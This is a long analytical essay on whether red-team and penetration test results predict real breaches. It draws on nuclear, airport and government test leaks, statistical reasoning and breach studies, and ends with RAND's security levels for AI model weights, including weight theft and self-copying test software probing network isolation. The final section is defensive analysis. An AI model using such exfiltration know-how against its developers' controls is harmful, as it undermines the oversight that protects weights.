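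Routes through suppliers and partners are among those that tests most often leave out. The SILENTSHIELD team crossed from one federal organization to another, but CISA notes that regular assessments rarely test such paths because of network ownership and legal agreements. DOT&E found that in 2021 the Pentagon's contracts with cloud companies did not let it independently test the companies' infrastructure. By 2023 newer contracts required such tests, but limited access still prevented them. DOT&E also cited the SolarWinds attackers, who erased signs of their presence and kept access to commercial networks for months.

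The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how much this gap can matter. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the theft and published *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft used to confirm logins to consumer accounts, and a flaw let them use it to open business mailboxes too. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and kept access to some for at least six weeks. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 using detailed logs and an alert that the department had written.

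A red team could have attacked the State Department for a year without testing this route, because the stolen key belonged to Microsoft. Even if all 22 organizations had repelled a red team the month before, the hackers could still have read their email. Those 22 results would also not have been independent evidence of protection against such an attack, since one stolen key opened mailboxes at all of the organizations.

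Microsoft could not find out how the hackers had obtained the key, so nobody can calculate how long the whole campaign took. The key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, a fault Microsoft could have found by checking the age of its keys, without a simulated attack.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. But investigations like this begin with a breach, so they don't show how often equally capable attackers fail. They can reveal a route that tests overlook, though not how likely it is to work.

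### Bribery, physical entry, damage and the law

Attackers can pay or threaten an employee, but TIBER-EU contracts forbid testers to do either. Testers can instead be given the access such an employee would provide, which is called a leg-up. Suppose they reach the objective in 60% of tests that start with this access. If an attacker has a 10% chance of recruiting a suitable employee, this route succeeds 6% of the time, and if the chance is 50%, it succeeds 30% of the time. The tests don't measure the chance of recruitment, so it has to be estimated from other evidence.

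Physical entry raises a similar problem. DOT&E counted six physical security assessments in 2023 separately from its tests during exercises. If one team tests only the building and another tests only the network, both may miss an attack that combines them, such as an intruder plugging a device into an office socket.

Real attackers can also cause damage that testers must avoid. CISA's imitation ransomware did not encrypt any files, whereas real ransomware can stop an organization from working. The threat of damage can affect defenders' decisions. At the industrial operator, defenders discovered the testers on a server that managed many other systems. CISA writes that in a real attack they would have had to shut it down, which would have disrupted hundreds of systems. The control team confirmed that the intruders were testers, so the defenders did not have to decide whether to shut down the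 server. In a real attack, they might have acted quickly and stopped it, or hesitated and let it continue.

The law constrains testers and attackers differently. Testers have permission, so they can continue after defenders catch them, while a criminal may face arrest or lose the equipment used for the attack. State hackers working from their own country have less reason to fear arrest. But testers, unlike real attackers, must report dangerous flaws. When the team at the industrial operator reported the flaw, it alerted the defenders and lost much of its access as a result.

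### Carrying a success probability over to an attacker

These differences bias test results in both directions. Fixed deadlines, off-limits supplier networks and bans on bribery or damage make a test easier to withstand than a determined state attack. Leg-ups, inside information and freedom from prosecution can make a test harder to withstand than most criminal attacks. Testers may also spend months on one organization, while many criminals would move on to an easier target.

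Suppose an organization runs many exercises and finds that testers reach the objective 30% of the time. The other figures here are also invented:

| Attacker | Gets in | Reaches the objective once inside | Whole campaign succeeds | Campaigns a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | 50% | 60% | 30% | – |
| Criminal groups | 15% | 40% | 6% | 2 |
| A state | 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

If the organization applies the testers' 30% to every real attacker, it expects 0.63 successful attacks a year and a 47% probability of a breach. If it uses the separate probabilities, it expects 0.19 successful attacks and a 17% probability of a breach. Applying the test result to every attacker therefore greatly overstates the overall danger, but understates the danger from the state by more than half. In this example, the errors would cancel only if the state attacked a little more than once a year.

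More tests would not correct this. A thousand exercises could establish the testers' 30% almost exactly and still leave the state's 72% unknown.

A test result can set a limit on an attacker's success probability if either the testers or the attacker are at least as capable as the other in every respect that matters. If testers have less time, weaker tools, fewer staff and less freedom to act than a state, the state should succeed at least as often as they do. If such a team reaches the objective unaided in 8 of 10 campaigns, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 44% to 97%. The 44% is a reasonable minimum for the state's success rate, but the 97% is not a maximum, because the state could do better than the testers.

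If a team of testers can do everything a certain criminal group can do and fails in all ten attempts, the 26% upper bound on the team's success rate also applies to that group. It would not apply to a group that bribes employees if the testers could not use bribery.

SILENTSHIELD nearly meets the condition for a minimum. Its team used known weaknesses, left the logs intact, reported the flaw it had used and still gained control of the agency's network. This is strong evidence that state hackers could have done the same at that time. The failure to reach two servers at the multi-site operator does not set a maximum on what a state could reach, because a state could have kept trying after three months. At the industrial operator, the systems the team reached while defenders were still removing its access are better evidence of danger than anything it reached after the defenders stood down.

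## Advance notice and training to the test

An exercise measures everyday protection only if the defenders behave as they would on any other day. Defenders who know the date can put more people on watch, and if they also know the scenario, they can put those people in the right place. An organization that faces similar tests year after year can learn to do well in them without becoming much harder for a real attacker to breach.

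### Knowing the date

Suppose one blue team detects 80% of attacks every week, while another detects 80% in weeks when it expects a test and 30% in other weeks (invented figures). The two teams are equally likely to detect five announced tests in a row, so an owner can't tell from such a run, however long, which team they have or whether it would catch most intruders in an ordinary week. A single unannounced test would help, because the first team is 2.7 times as likely as the second to detect it, and the second is 3.5 times as likely as the first to miss it.

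If the owner announces tests in four weeks of the year and real attacks are equally likely in any week, the uneven team detects 34% of the attacks.

An outsider often has to judge tests that were supposed to be secret. The table shows how strongly a run of detections favours the steady team, for different probabilities that someone gave the uneven team the dates of all the tests in the series.

| Chance of a leak | After 1 detection | After 5 | After 10 |
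|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 135 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 58 | 99 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The factor cannot exceed one divided by the chance of a leak, because a leak explains a long run of passed tests as well as good defences do. With a 5% chance of a leak, tests after the first ten add almost nothing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at US nuclear power plants with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on 80 evaluations from 1991 to 2001, each consisting of several exercises. The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the site during the exercises. Many plants also used the time to strengthen their defences.

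| Defences, according to the reports | Evaluations | Attackers won at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Extra guards, training, barriers or defensive positions | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Only what the security plan specified | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The plants chose how much to prepare, though, so some of the gap may exist because better-run plants prepared more. The reports also missed some of the preparation. They mentioned extra guards in only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used them in 52 of the first 55, with 80% more guards on average than their plans specified. So at least 7 of the 35 evaluations in the second row must have involved extra guards. If extra guards help, the table probably understates the effect of preparation.

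After the exercises, plants could return to their old defences, and the NRC could not object because the additions were not part of their security plans. In November 2000 the NRC banned plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for the exercises. It carried out only eight more evaluations before suspending the programme in September 2001.

The NRC relaunched the programme in 2004 and shortened the notice to between 8 and 12 weeks. But in the three inspections GAO observed for its 2006 report, the NRC followed the same timetable of day and night attacks. The attackers usually started soon after the agreed period began, so guards could have guessed the approximate hour.

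### Knowing the scenario

General alertness helps against any attack, whereas knowing the scenario helps only against the attack in that scenario and can even weaken the defences elsewhere. If a blue team moves its analysts to the payments server because it expects an attack there, it may do very well in the test while leaving the customer database almost unwatched.

In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. They won all four, and the site's manager became suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the defenders had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did. But the investigators also watched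 the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and said nobody should rely on them.

The manager was right to be suspicious of such a good result. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the guards had a 10% chance of winning each of the two harder attacks without inside knowledge and a 90% chance with it, and that the manager initially put the chance of a leak at 5%. Two wins would raise the probability of a leak to 81%. This calculation assumes the simulations were accurate, but they could have underestimated the guards.

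The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Y-12 and neighbouring sites. Several said that exercise plans had leaked as far back as the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether they would use a diversion. Guards reportedly knew the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. In other accounts, managers substituted their best-prepared guards, or guards smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots.

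The DOE Office of Inspector General found this testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained guards at the most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. Either explanation would account for a high success rate, but only the training would also help against real attackers.

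A leak can also identify the testers. In 2006, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned covert tests at 14 airports. On 28 April, while testing at the third airport was under way, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, sent a warning to about 388 of its staff. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reproduces the warning, which described boarding passes with altered dates and a female tester whose identity card showed a woman of a different ethnicity. A senior official began recalling the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. Nobody told the testers about the warning, so they had no chance to change their methods or staff for the remaining 11 airports.

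The TSA replied that airport police had spread the news a day earlier, that its duty officer had not intended a tip-off, and that there was no evidence the message had compromised the tests. The inspector general rejected this defence. The investigation's report gives no detection rates from before and after the message, so the size of any effect is unknown. The DHS Office of Inspector General adds that advance notice makes results useless for comparing airports. If the later airports had caught more testers than the first, the reason might have been that their staff had read the warning.

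Under the NRC's normal procedure, a nuclear plant receives the plans for a mock attack in advance. According to the NRC, its inspectors write the scenarios, the mock attackers turn them into detailed plans, and the plant uses those plans to prepare the exercise's referees and simulations. The attack comes about two weeks after the planning visit, a gap that will grow to three weeks in 2027. The test therefore depends on the staff who prepare the exercise keeping the plans from the guards. In 2006, GAO saw a plant employee make gestures during a safety check that could have revealed that evening's targets.

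### Preparing for the test instead of the threat

Defenders can also learn a test over several years without any leak. Nuclear plants design their security around an official description of the attackers they must withstand, including their number, training and weapons. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to withstand an attack essentially depends on how closely the attack resembles this description. At one plant, guards left outer positions covering a breach in the perimeter once they had counted as many attackers as the description specified, although a real attack could have involved more people.

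A blue team can learn a red team's habits in a similar way, because the replay after an exercise shows which tools the testers used. Suppose the blue team writes a rule that recognizes the testers' remote-control software, and its detection rate against that team rises from 30% to 90%. The detection rate for real attacks rises to 60% if half of real attackers use the same software, but stays at 30% if none do. Another test by the same team with the same tools would show 90% in both cases.

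Repeating a scenario after the owner has repaired only the reported paths is even more misleading. In the earlier example of 40 equally difficult paths, closing ten reduced an attacker's success probability only from 87% to 79%. A test limited to those ten paths would succeed 40% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards.

Vendors of security software can also prepare for a published evaluation if they know in advance which hacking group it will imitate. A vendor can tune its product to that group's known methods and score well without improving detection of other attackers. Buyers would learn more if the evaluators also used some methods they had kept secret from the vendors.

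Repeated testing can also concentrate improvements in the parts of a network that are tested. DOT&E found that some parts of military networks were well defended after several rounds of assessment and improvement, but that the commands' supporting organizations had more room for improvement. Results from the most heavily tested parts would therefore overstate how well the whole network is protected.

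Preparing for a test can still produce real protection. One nuclear plant spent $37 million in the six months between a poor inspection and the next one. It raised guard posts to give a better view and demolished buildings that could have concealed attackers. These changes would make most attacks harder, including ones that no inspector has tried.

### What announced tests can show

Safety is one reason to announce a test. Power Magazine reports that the NRC gives notice partly to protect people and plant operations. Guards at a nuclear plant carry real weapons, and some must protect the reactor while others take part in the exercise. Immediately before a covert test at an airport, the TSA's own testers notify the people who need to know, so that nobody mistakes the testers for real attackers.

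Announced tests also train people, and NRC staff used this argument to propose changes to the mock attacks. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues that rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The staff wanted plants to focus on finding and correcting weaknesses, and proposed letting them write the detailed scenarios. The NRC would still choose the targets, directions of attack and attackers' capabilities, and would approve the finished scenarios.

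In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved both changes. After the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, plants will run the exercises and the NRC will only observe. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to the end of independent, agency-led inspections. The NRC's own staff had raised concerns about independence and conflicts of interest. Plants may well learn more from writing scenarios, but a successful defence will be weaker evidence of protection if people who work for the plant wrote the scenario.

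Announced tests can also measure how well defenders perform at their best, and they are most informative when the defenders lose. Attackers won at least one exercise in 10 of the 45 evaluations where plants had strengthened their defences, and those plants would probably have done no better on an ordinary day.

An owner can learn more by combining announced and unannounced tests. A blue team that detects 80% of announced attacks and 30% of unannounced ones has the necessary skills and equipment, so it may need more people on ordinary shifts. If it detects only 30% of each, being alert to a test makes no difference, and the owner should look at the team's sensors and training.

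### Remedies and their costs

The owner can tell defenders that a test will start at a random time within a long period. If they can stay fully alert for four weeks of a 26-week period, there is a 15% chance that they are alert when the test starts. The expected detection rate is then 38%, fairly close to the ordinary 30%. With an eight-week period, the expected detection rate would be 55%.

As the end of the period approaches without a test, defenders can work out that one must come soon. The owner could avoid this by giving the test a 1 in 26 chance of starting each week, but then there would be a 36% chance of no test in the first 26 weeks. Testers would also have to stay available throughout. DOT&E's long operations let red teams choose when to act, but occupy skilled people who are already in short supply.

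Notice does less harm if organizations have to keep the improvements they make for a test. When GAO compared the two programmes in 2003, DOE gave its own nuclear sites up to a year's notice but required them to add any upgrades to their security plans, and its inspectors returned to check. DOE also tested every year, and its officials told GAO that this forced sites to maintain their standards. Wackenhut adopted a cheaper remedy at Oak Ridge after managers learned that stand-by guards had joined exercises. It recorded where the guards were at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. A company could similarly test whichever security shift is on duty.

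Changing the test team removes the advantage defenders gain from knowing the old team's tools. The new team needs time to learn about the organization, and a different result may reflect the team rather than the defences. To separate these effects, the old team could repeat one scenario in the year the new team starts, but this would add the cost of another test.

To keep scenarios secret, the testers could prepare eight, let the control team check them all for safety, and draw two at random on the day. Even if the full list leaked, the defenders would have to prepare for eight attacks. But most of the testers' preparation would go unused. DOE already selects scenarios from an approved catalogue for each site, but according to the NRC, the site's own assessment team writes those scenarios.

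Bank exercises limit advance knowledge to a small control team, which makes a leak less likely. If each insider has an independent 2% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five insiders and 55% with 40. But a small group may lack the expertise to check the test. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes a leak at Y-12, where inspectors sent a written test for guards to a few "trusted agents" for review. Federal officials at DOE sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check such questions, so the agents included contractor staff. One of them forwarded the test to a manager outside the group, and supervisors then circulated it, with the answers, as a training aid. An inspector happened to find a copy in a patrol car the night before the test.

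DOE's inspectors later started using encrypted emails that recipients could not forward. Owners can also log who opens the test plans, or give each insider a version with a different false detail and see whether the defenders prepare for it. They can compare the blue team's staffing and searches just before a test with those in ordinary weeks. These checks help only if someone does them. Y-12's newer laser equipment could record each participant's activity and reveal some kinds of tampering, but nobody had reconstructed the two exercises that the investigators reviewed in 2003.

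The test agreement should also require anyone who learns of a leak to tell the testers immediately. The inspectors at Y-12 in 2012 found the leak in time and rewrote their questions, which the airport testers never had the chance to do.

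## Whether test results predict later breaches

No published study appears to have followed many tested organizations for several years to see whether those that repelled the testers suffered fewer breaches. Such a study would be the direct way to find out how well test results predict breaches. Neither insurers nor regulators appear to have released such a comparison in 2025 or 2026.

Secrecy is part of the reason. According to Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), non-disclosure agreements nearly always keep the findings of penetration tests private, and even the busiest testers rarely complete more than about 20 tests a year. Insurers know which clients make claims, but Pain and Romanosky (2026) write in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that most insurers have a limited view of clients' internal security and still struggle to tell high-risk clients from low-risk ones.

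Researchers have instead compared incidents with other measurements of security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 such studies, 11 of them from industry. Fast patching and a small attack surface, meaning few services and settings that an intruder could exploit, were most consistently associated with fewer incidents. The reviewers discuss no findings about test results, but they looked for studies of controls and procedures, so they might have passed over a study of test results.

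### Security measurements and later incidents

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, an early study by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues published in 2015, came close to the right design because its measurements preceded the breaches. It used 258 features of organizations' networks that outsiders can measure without the organizations' cooperation, including misconfigured systems and malicious traffic such as spam. These features helped predict which organizations would later report a breach. The study counted an unreported breach as no breach. Two of the researchers also belonged to QuadMetrics, a company that offered security ratings.

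Insurance claims are a better outcome measure in one respect, because clients have a financial reason to report losses. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each safeguard, it divided the incident rate among organizations without the safeguard by the rate among those with it. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings.

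That ratio probably depends on very few organizations without the safeguard, because 96% of those surveyed had it. If the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the same group, the rates were about 8% with the safeguard and 45% without it. Marsh McLennan doesn't give the sample size, but in a sample of 500, 20 organizations would have lacked the safeguard and about nine of them would have had an incident. The exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of 20 is 23% to 68%.

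The broker also considered each safeguard separately, without adjusting for size or for other safeguards. Organizations that required a second login factor for administrators had more incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). The gap is more plausibly due to chance or to other differences between the organizations, because an extra login step is unlikely to cause incidents.

Among insurance evidence, a follow-up study comes closest to addressing testing. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organizations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that those that ran red-team tests also had better outcomes. Both comparisons concern whether an organization holds exercises, so one whose testers reached every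 objective would count the same as one whose testers reached none.

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in these results because it sells insurance and security advice, and it planned to use the 2023 findings in its own model of clients' losses. This doesn't prove bias, since a model that predicts losses badly would be of little use to the company. But the reports did not go through academic peer review, and outsiders can't check the data. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* raises the same concerns about industry studies in general, though its reviewers are somewhat reassured that the safeguards that did best were mostly routine work that is hard to sell.

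### When more security goes with more breaches

The best attempt to separate cause from correlation is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey, which 81% of the selected firms answered, and covers 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government security directive. In a simple regression, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. This may be because firms added precautions after an attack, or because they knew they were attractive targets.

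To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with its chance of an incident. Their variable was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the directive. Using it reversed the sign of the estimated effect. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six basic precautions lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

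The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. It also depends on the assumption that firms that implemented the directive differed from other firms only in their precautions. They may also have had more careful staff, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes the staff's effect to the precautions. The outcome also included attempted attacks that the firm had to handle, so a firm that noticed more attempts would look less secure.

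In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme showed more generally how simple statistical relationships produce spurious results. They concluded that the evidence could not yet show which security measures reduce harm.

Red-team exercises are open to the same problem because large organizations are more likely to commission them. In the Israeli data, more than 80% of large, high-revenue firms in risky industries with a significant internet presence had to handle an incident within a year, compared with 20% of small firms with low revenue and little internet presence. The figures below are invented. Exercises cut the breach rate by a quarter in both groups:

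| Organizations | Number | Breached within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with exercises | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| Large, without | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Small, with exercises | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| Small, without | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All with exercises | 1,000 | 126 (12.6%) |
| All without | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

An analyst who saw only the last two rows would conclude that exercises nearly double the risk.

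Better detection has a similar effect. Suppose exercises reduce actual breaches from 10% to 8% a year but raise the share that defenders notice from 40% to 70%. Reported breaches then rise from 4% to 5.6%.

Breaches can also lead to testing. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same organizations over several years. Those that had an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve their basic controls by the next interview, while those with minor incidents showed no clear change. If organizations also commission their first red team after a serious breach, red teams will be correlated with breaches in a survey that doesn't account for dates.

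### High success rates and low breach rates

Red teams often succeed. In 89% of US Coast Guard assessments, testers took over administrator accounts. Serious breaches are much rarer, though how rare depends heavily on the definition. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2025), 79% of medium and large businesses reported an incident within a year, usually phishing. Only 36% of those that had an incident reported any impact, or 28% of all the businesses. Marsh McLennan's figure is lower still, at 9.6%, although it includes notices to insurers about events that caused no insured loss.

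Take 5% as the yearly incidence of serious breaches and 90% as the success probability of a determined campaign. The breach probability formula then gives the number of campaigns a year:

λ = −ln(1 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.057

The average organization would face about 0.06 determined campaigns a year, or one every 17 to 18 years. On this explanation, most organizations avoid serious breaches because capable attackers rarely target them, not because their defences would hold.

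There are at least two other explanations. Many successful intrusions may never come to light, or test teams may be much better than the attackers that organizations usually face. Each of these sets of invented figures produces the same 5% recorded incidence:

| Explanation | Success probability | Campaigns a year for each organization | Successes per 1,000 organizations | Successes discovered | Failed campaigns per 1,000 organizations |
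|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few determined attackers | 90% | 0.06 | 51 | 51 | 6 |
| Three in four breaches undiscovered | 90% | 0.23 | 205 | 51 | 23 |
| Attackers weaker than testers | 5% | 1.03 | 51 | 51 | 975 |

If an organization begins to attract one determined attacker a year, the first explanation implies that its breach probability rises from 5% to 59%. Under the third explanation, its risk hardly changes if the new attackers are no better than the old ones, because it was already facing about one campaign a year.

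The last three columns show which data would distinguish the explanations. Investigators could look for undiscovered breaches by searching the logs and machines of a random sample of organizations that believe they have had none. The second explanation predicts about 150 undiscovered breaches a year per 1,000 organizations, while the others predict almost none. Finding many old intrusions would be strong evidence for the second explanation, but finding few would be weaker evidence against it, since a careful intruder erases traces.

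Counting failed campaigns would test the third explanation. *A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* describes a promising data set that combines attempted email attacks and breaches with vulnerabilities and precautions at just under 1,000 small and medium UK firms. But a blocked email doesn't show whether the sender would have tried again. Researchers would have to group attempts by attacker and record how long each attacker persisted. Otherwise, they would count thousands of automated emails as failed campaigns.

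Testers could also provide evidence by imitating ordinary criminals, using only common tools and giving up after a week or two. If their probability of success fell from 90% to around 5%, the third explanation would become much more plausible.

These explanations may all be partly true. Test results and breach figures may also measure different things, because a test team succeeds when it takes over an administrator's account, while a criminal who does the same but steals nothing may never appear in the breach figures.

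### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would begin by giving every organization the same test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends writing an emulation plan, an ordered list of an attacker's actions, and carrying it out identically each time. The review also warns that ambiguous scoping makes tests hard to compare. Organizers should also assign the test teams at random, so that weak organizations can't choose weak testers.

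An organization that testers breached may make repairs and be better protected a year later than one that narrowly kept them out. A bad result could then seem to predict fewer breaches. Researchers should therefore have a second team test each organization after the repairs, and use that result as the predictor.

Researchers should use confirmed unauthorized access to the kind of system the testers targeted as the outcome, whether or not it caused a financial loss. Investigators who don't know the test results should decide which incidents count. They should search every organization for old intrusions once a year, with equal effort, because otherwise the organizations with the best detection would appear to suffer the most breaches. The researchers would also have to adjust for each organization's size and industry, and record attempted attacks.

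The required sample depends on how strongly results predict breaches. Let q be the share of organizations that repel the testers and r the ratio of their breach rate to that of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation gives:

breaches needed = 7.85 / (q × (1 − q) × (ln r)²)

If organizations that lose to the testers suffer breaches at a rate of 5% a year, a three-year study would need roughly this many organizations:

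| Yearly breach rate of those that repelled the testers | If half repel them | If a tenth repel them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 190 | 350 |
| 2.5% | 620 | 1,370 |
| 4.35% (13% lower than the others) | 12,400 | 32,700 |

The last row uses a difference as small as the 13% that Marsh reported for breach drills. Detecting it would require more organizations than any red-team programme is likely to test. Detecting a twofold difference would require 1,370 organizations, and a programme the size of CISA's, with 143 assessments a year, would need almost ten years to recruit them.

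If testers succeed nine times out of ten, it would help to grade the results by time to objective instead of pass or fail. Researchers could then divide organizations at the median time, which makes the two groups equal in size. About 620 organizations would be enough, provided that the half where testers took longer suffers half as many breaches as the other half.

Cheap automated tests could provide another measure. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analyses 400 attacks by language models on a single vulnerable system. It suggests that an organization could run 100 trials and report a success rate with a confidence interval, at a cost comparable to $0.30 to $0.60 a run. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully exploited the system in 85% of runs. Because the paper covers only one target, such tests might complement a red team in the study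 but couldn't replace it.

A three-year follow-up is a compromise between sample size and relevance. If a tenth of organizations repel the testers, the study would need about 3,900 organizations with one year of follow-up, compared with 1,370 with three. With ten years, most of the breaches would happen to networks that barely resembled the ones tested. The researchers should publish breaches by year since the test, because a result that predicts breaches well in the first year may be useless by the third.

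Keeping organizations in the study would be difficult. In the UK government's survey, 44% of the organizations that had agreed to take part in the next round did not do so. If the study lost that share after each of the first two years, it would observe the average organization for less than two of the three years and would need about 2,200 organizations instead of 1,370. A regulator that can compel participation, or an insurer that makes it a condition of cover, could keep organizations in the study more easily.

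Researchers could already make a crude version of the comparison with the UK panel, which records which businesses hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate that requires independent technical testing. In 2024, 15% of businesses had one. Researchers could check whether holders later suffered fewer harmful incidents than similar businesses without the certificate. They could not compare good results with bad ones, because the panel does not distinguish businesses that failed the test and never got the certificate from those that never applied.

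Even the full study would mainly measure protection against common attackers. If one organization in a thousand faces a determined state campaign each year, 1,370 organizations followed for three years would face only about four, far too few to show whether a good test result predicts how such campaigns turn out.

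## What AI labs and regulators say about testing weight security

State campaigns are among the main threats to companies that develop advanced AI, and such a study could hardly measure them. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to describe how well labs would need to protect weights against different attackers.

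### Five levels and five kinds of attacker

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to a category of attacker. The figures for staff, time and budget are rough ceilings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attacker categories.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
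| SL2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| SL3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| SL4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states |

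The budgets cover a single operation and exclude resources the attackers already have. Criminal groups at SL3 have major attack infrastructure, and states at SL4 and SL5 can intercept communications and give their hackers legal cover. SL3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have less money and skill but start with access.

### What "likely" could mean

RAND does not define "likely" as a probability or specify a test that would show a system meets that standard. The choice of probability makes a large difference. The table assumes independent campaigns by attackers of the relevant category.

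| Highest success probability that counts as "likely thwart" | Chance that at least one of five campaigns succeeds | Repelled campaigns needed to support the claim (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |

At SL4, with $10 million per campaign, even the loosest reading would require $50 million of testing, and the strictest would require $590 million.

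The word "most" is also ambiguous. A system that stops 60% of state operations might offer no protection at all against the other 40%.

The wording is weakest at SL5, which requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would hold. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for that level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write instead that the system "could plausibly thwart" such operations. Neither version includes a number that testers could check.

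RAND scores how likely 38 methods of attack, from bribery to password guessing, are to succeed, on a scale of 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. But it assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and it counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The scores therefore can't be combined to estimate the chance of stealing weights from a lab at SL3.

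RAND uses the scores mainly to assign safeguards to security levels. It calls the resulting lists benchmarks, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. An auditor can check whether a lab has adopted every safeguard on the SL3 list, but this doesn't show whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

The experts broadly agreed on the safeguards listed for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. With so few tests at that level, a Bayesian estimate would depend almost entirely on which expert supplied the prior.

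### The tests RAND recommends

At SL1, RAND asks only for a yearly internal review. At SL2, an accredited outside organization has to review the system and carry out a penetration test before the lab considers it secure.

SL3 adds continuous penetration testing, physical security tests and a well-funded outside red team of elite testers. RAND wants this team to see the system's design and code, receive employee credentials and get any other access it needs to test a particular part. At SL4 the testers should also have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. One group starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out. The lab also places software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, which tests the network's isolation far more often than people could.

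RAND's recommendations describe the testers and their access in some detail, but they don't set a number of test campaigns, a minimum duration or a maximum success rate. The closest thing to a pass mark is a rule on independent layers of defence, which asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Testers try each one separately, and the lab should treat a breach of any layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

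Suppose testers get through each layer 30% of the time. If the layers' failures were statistically independent, an attacker would get through two layers 9% of the time and four layers 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has recruited someone who can bypass every layer. The overall probability of success with four layers is then 5.8%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 5%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this shared weakness.

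Limits on outgoing data are easier to measure. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the data leaving the protected area to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leave over the network. RAND warns that attackers might need only a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy can still be useful. A tenth would take two years. This minimum time doesn't depend on the attackers' skill if the limit works and there is no other way out. Testers can check the limit by trying to exceed it, but they would still need to look for unprotected copies and ways to carry a disk out of the building.

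### What an ordinary contract could represent

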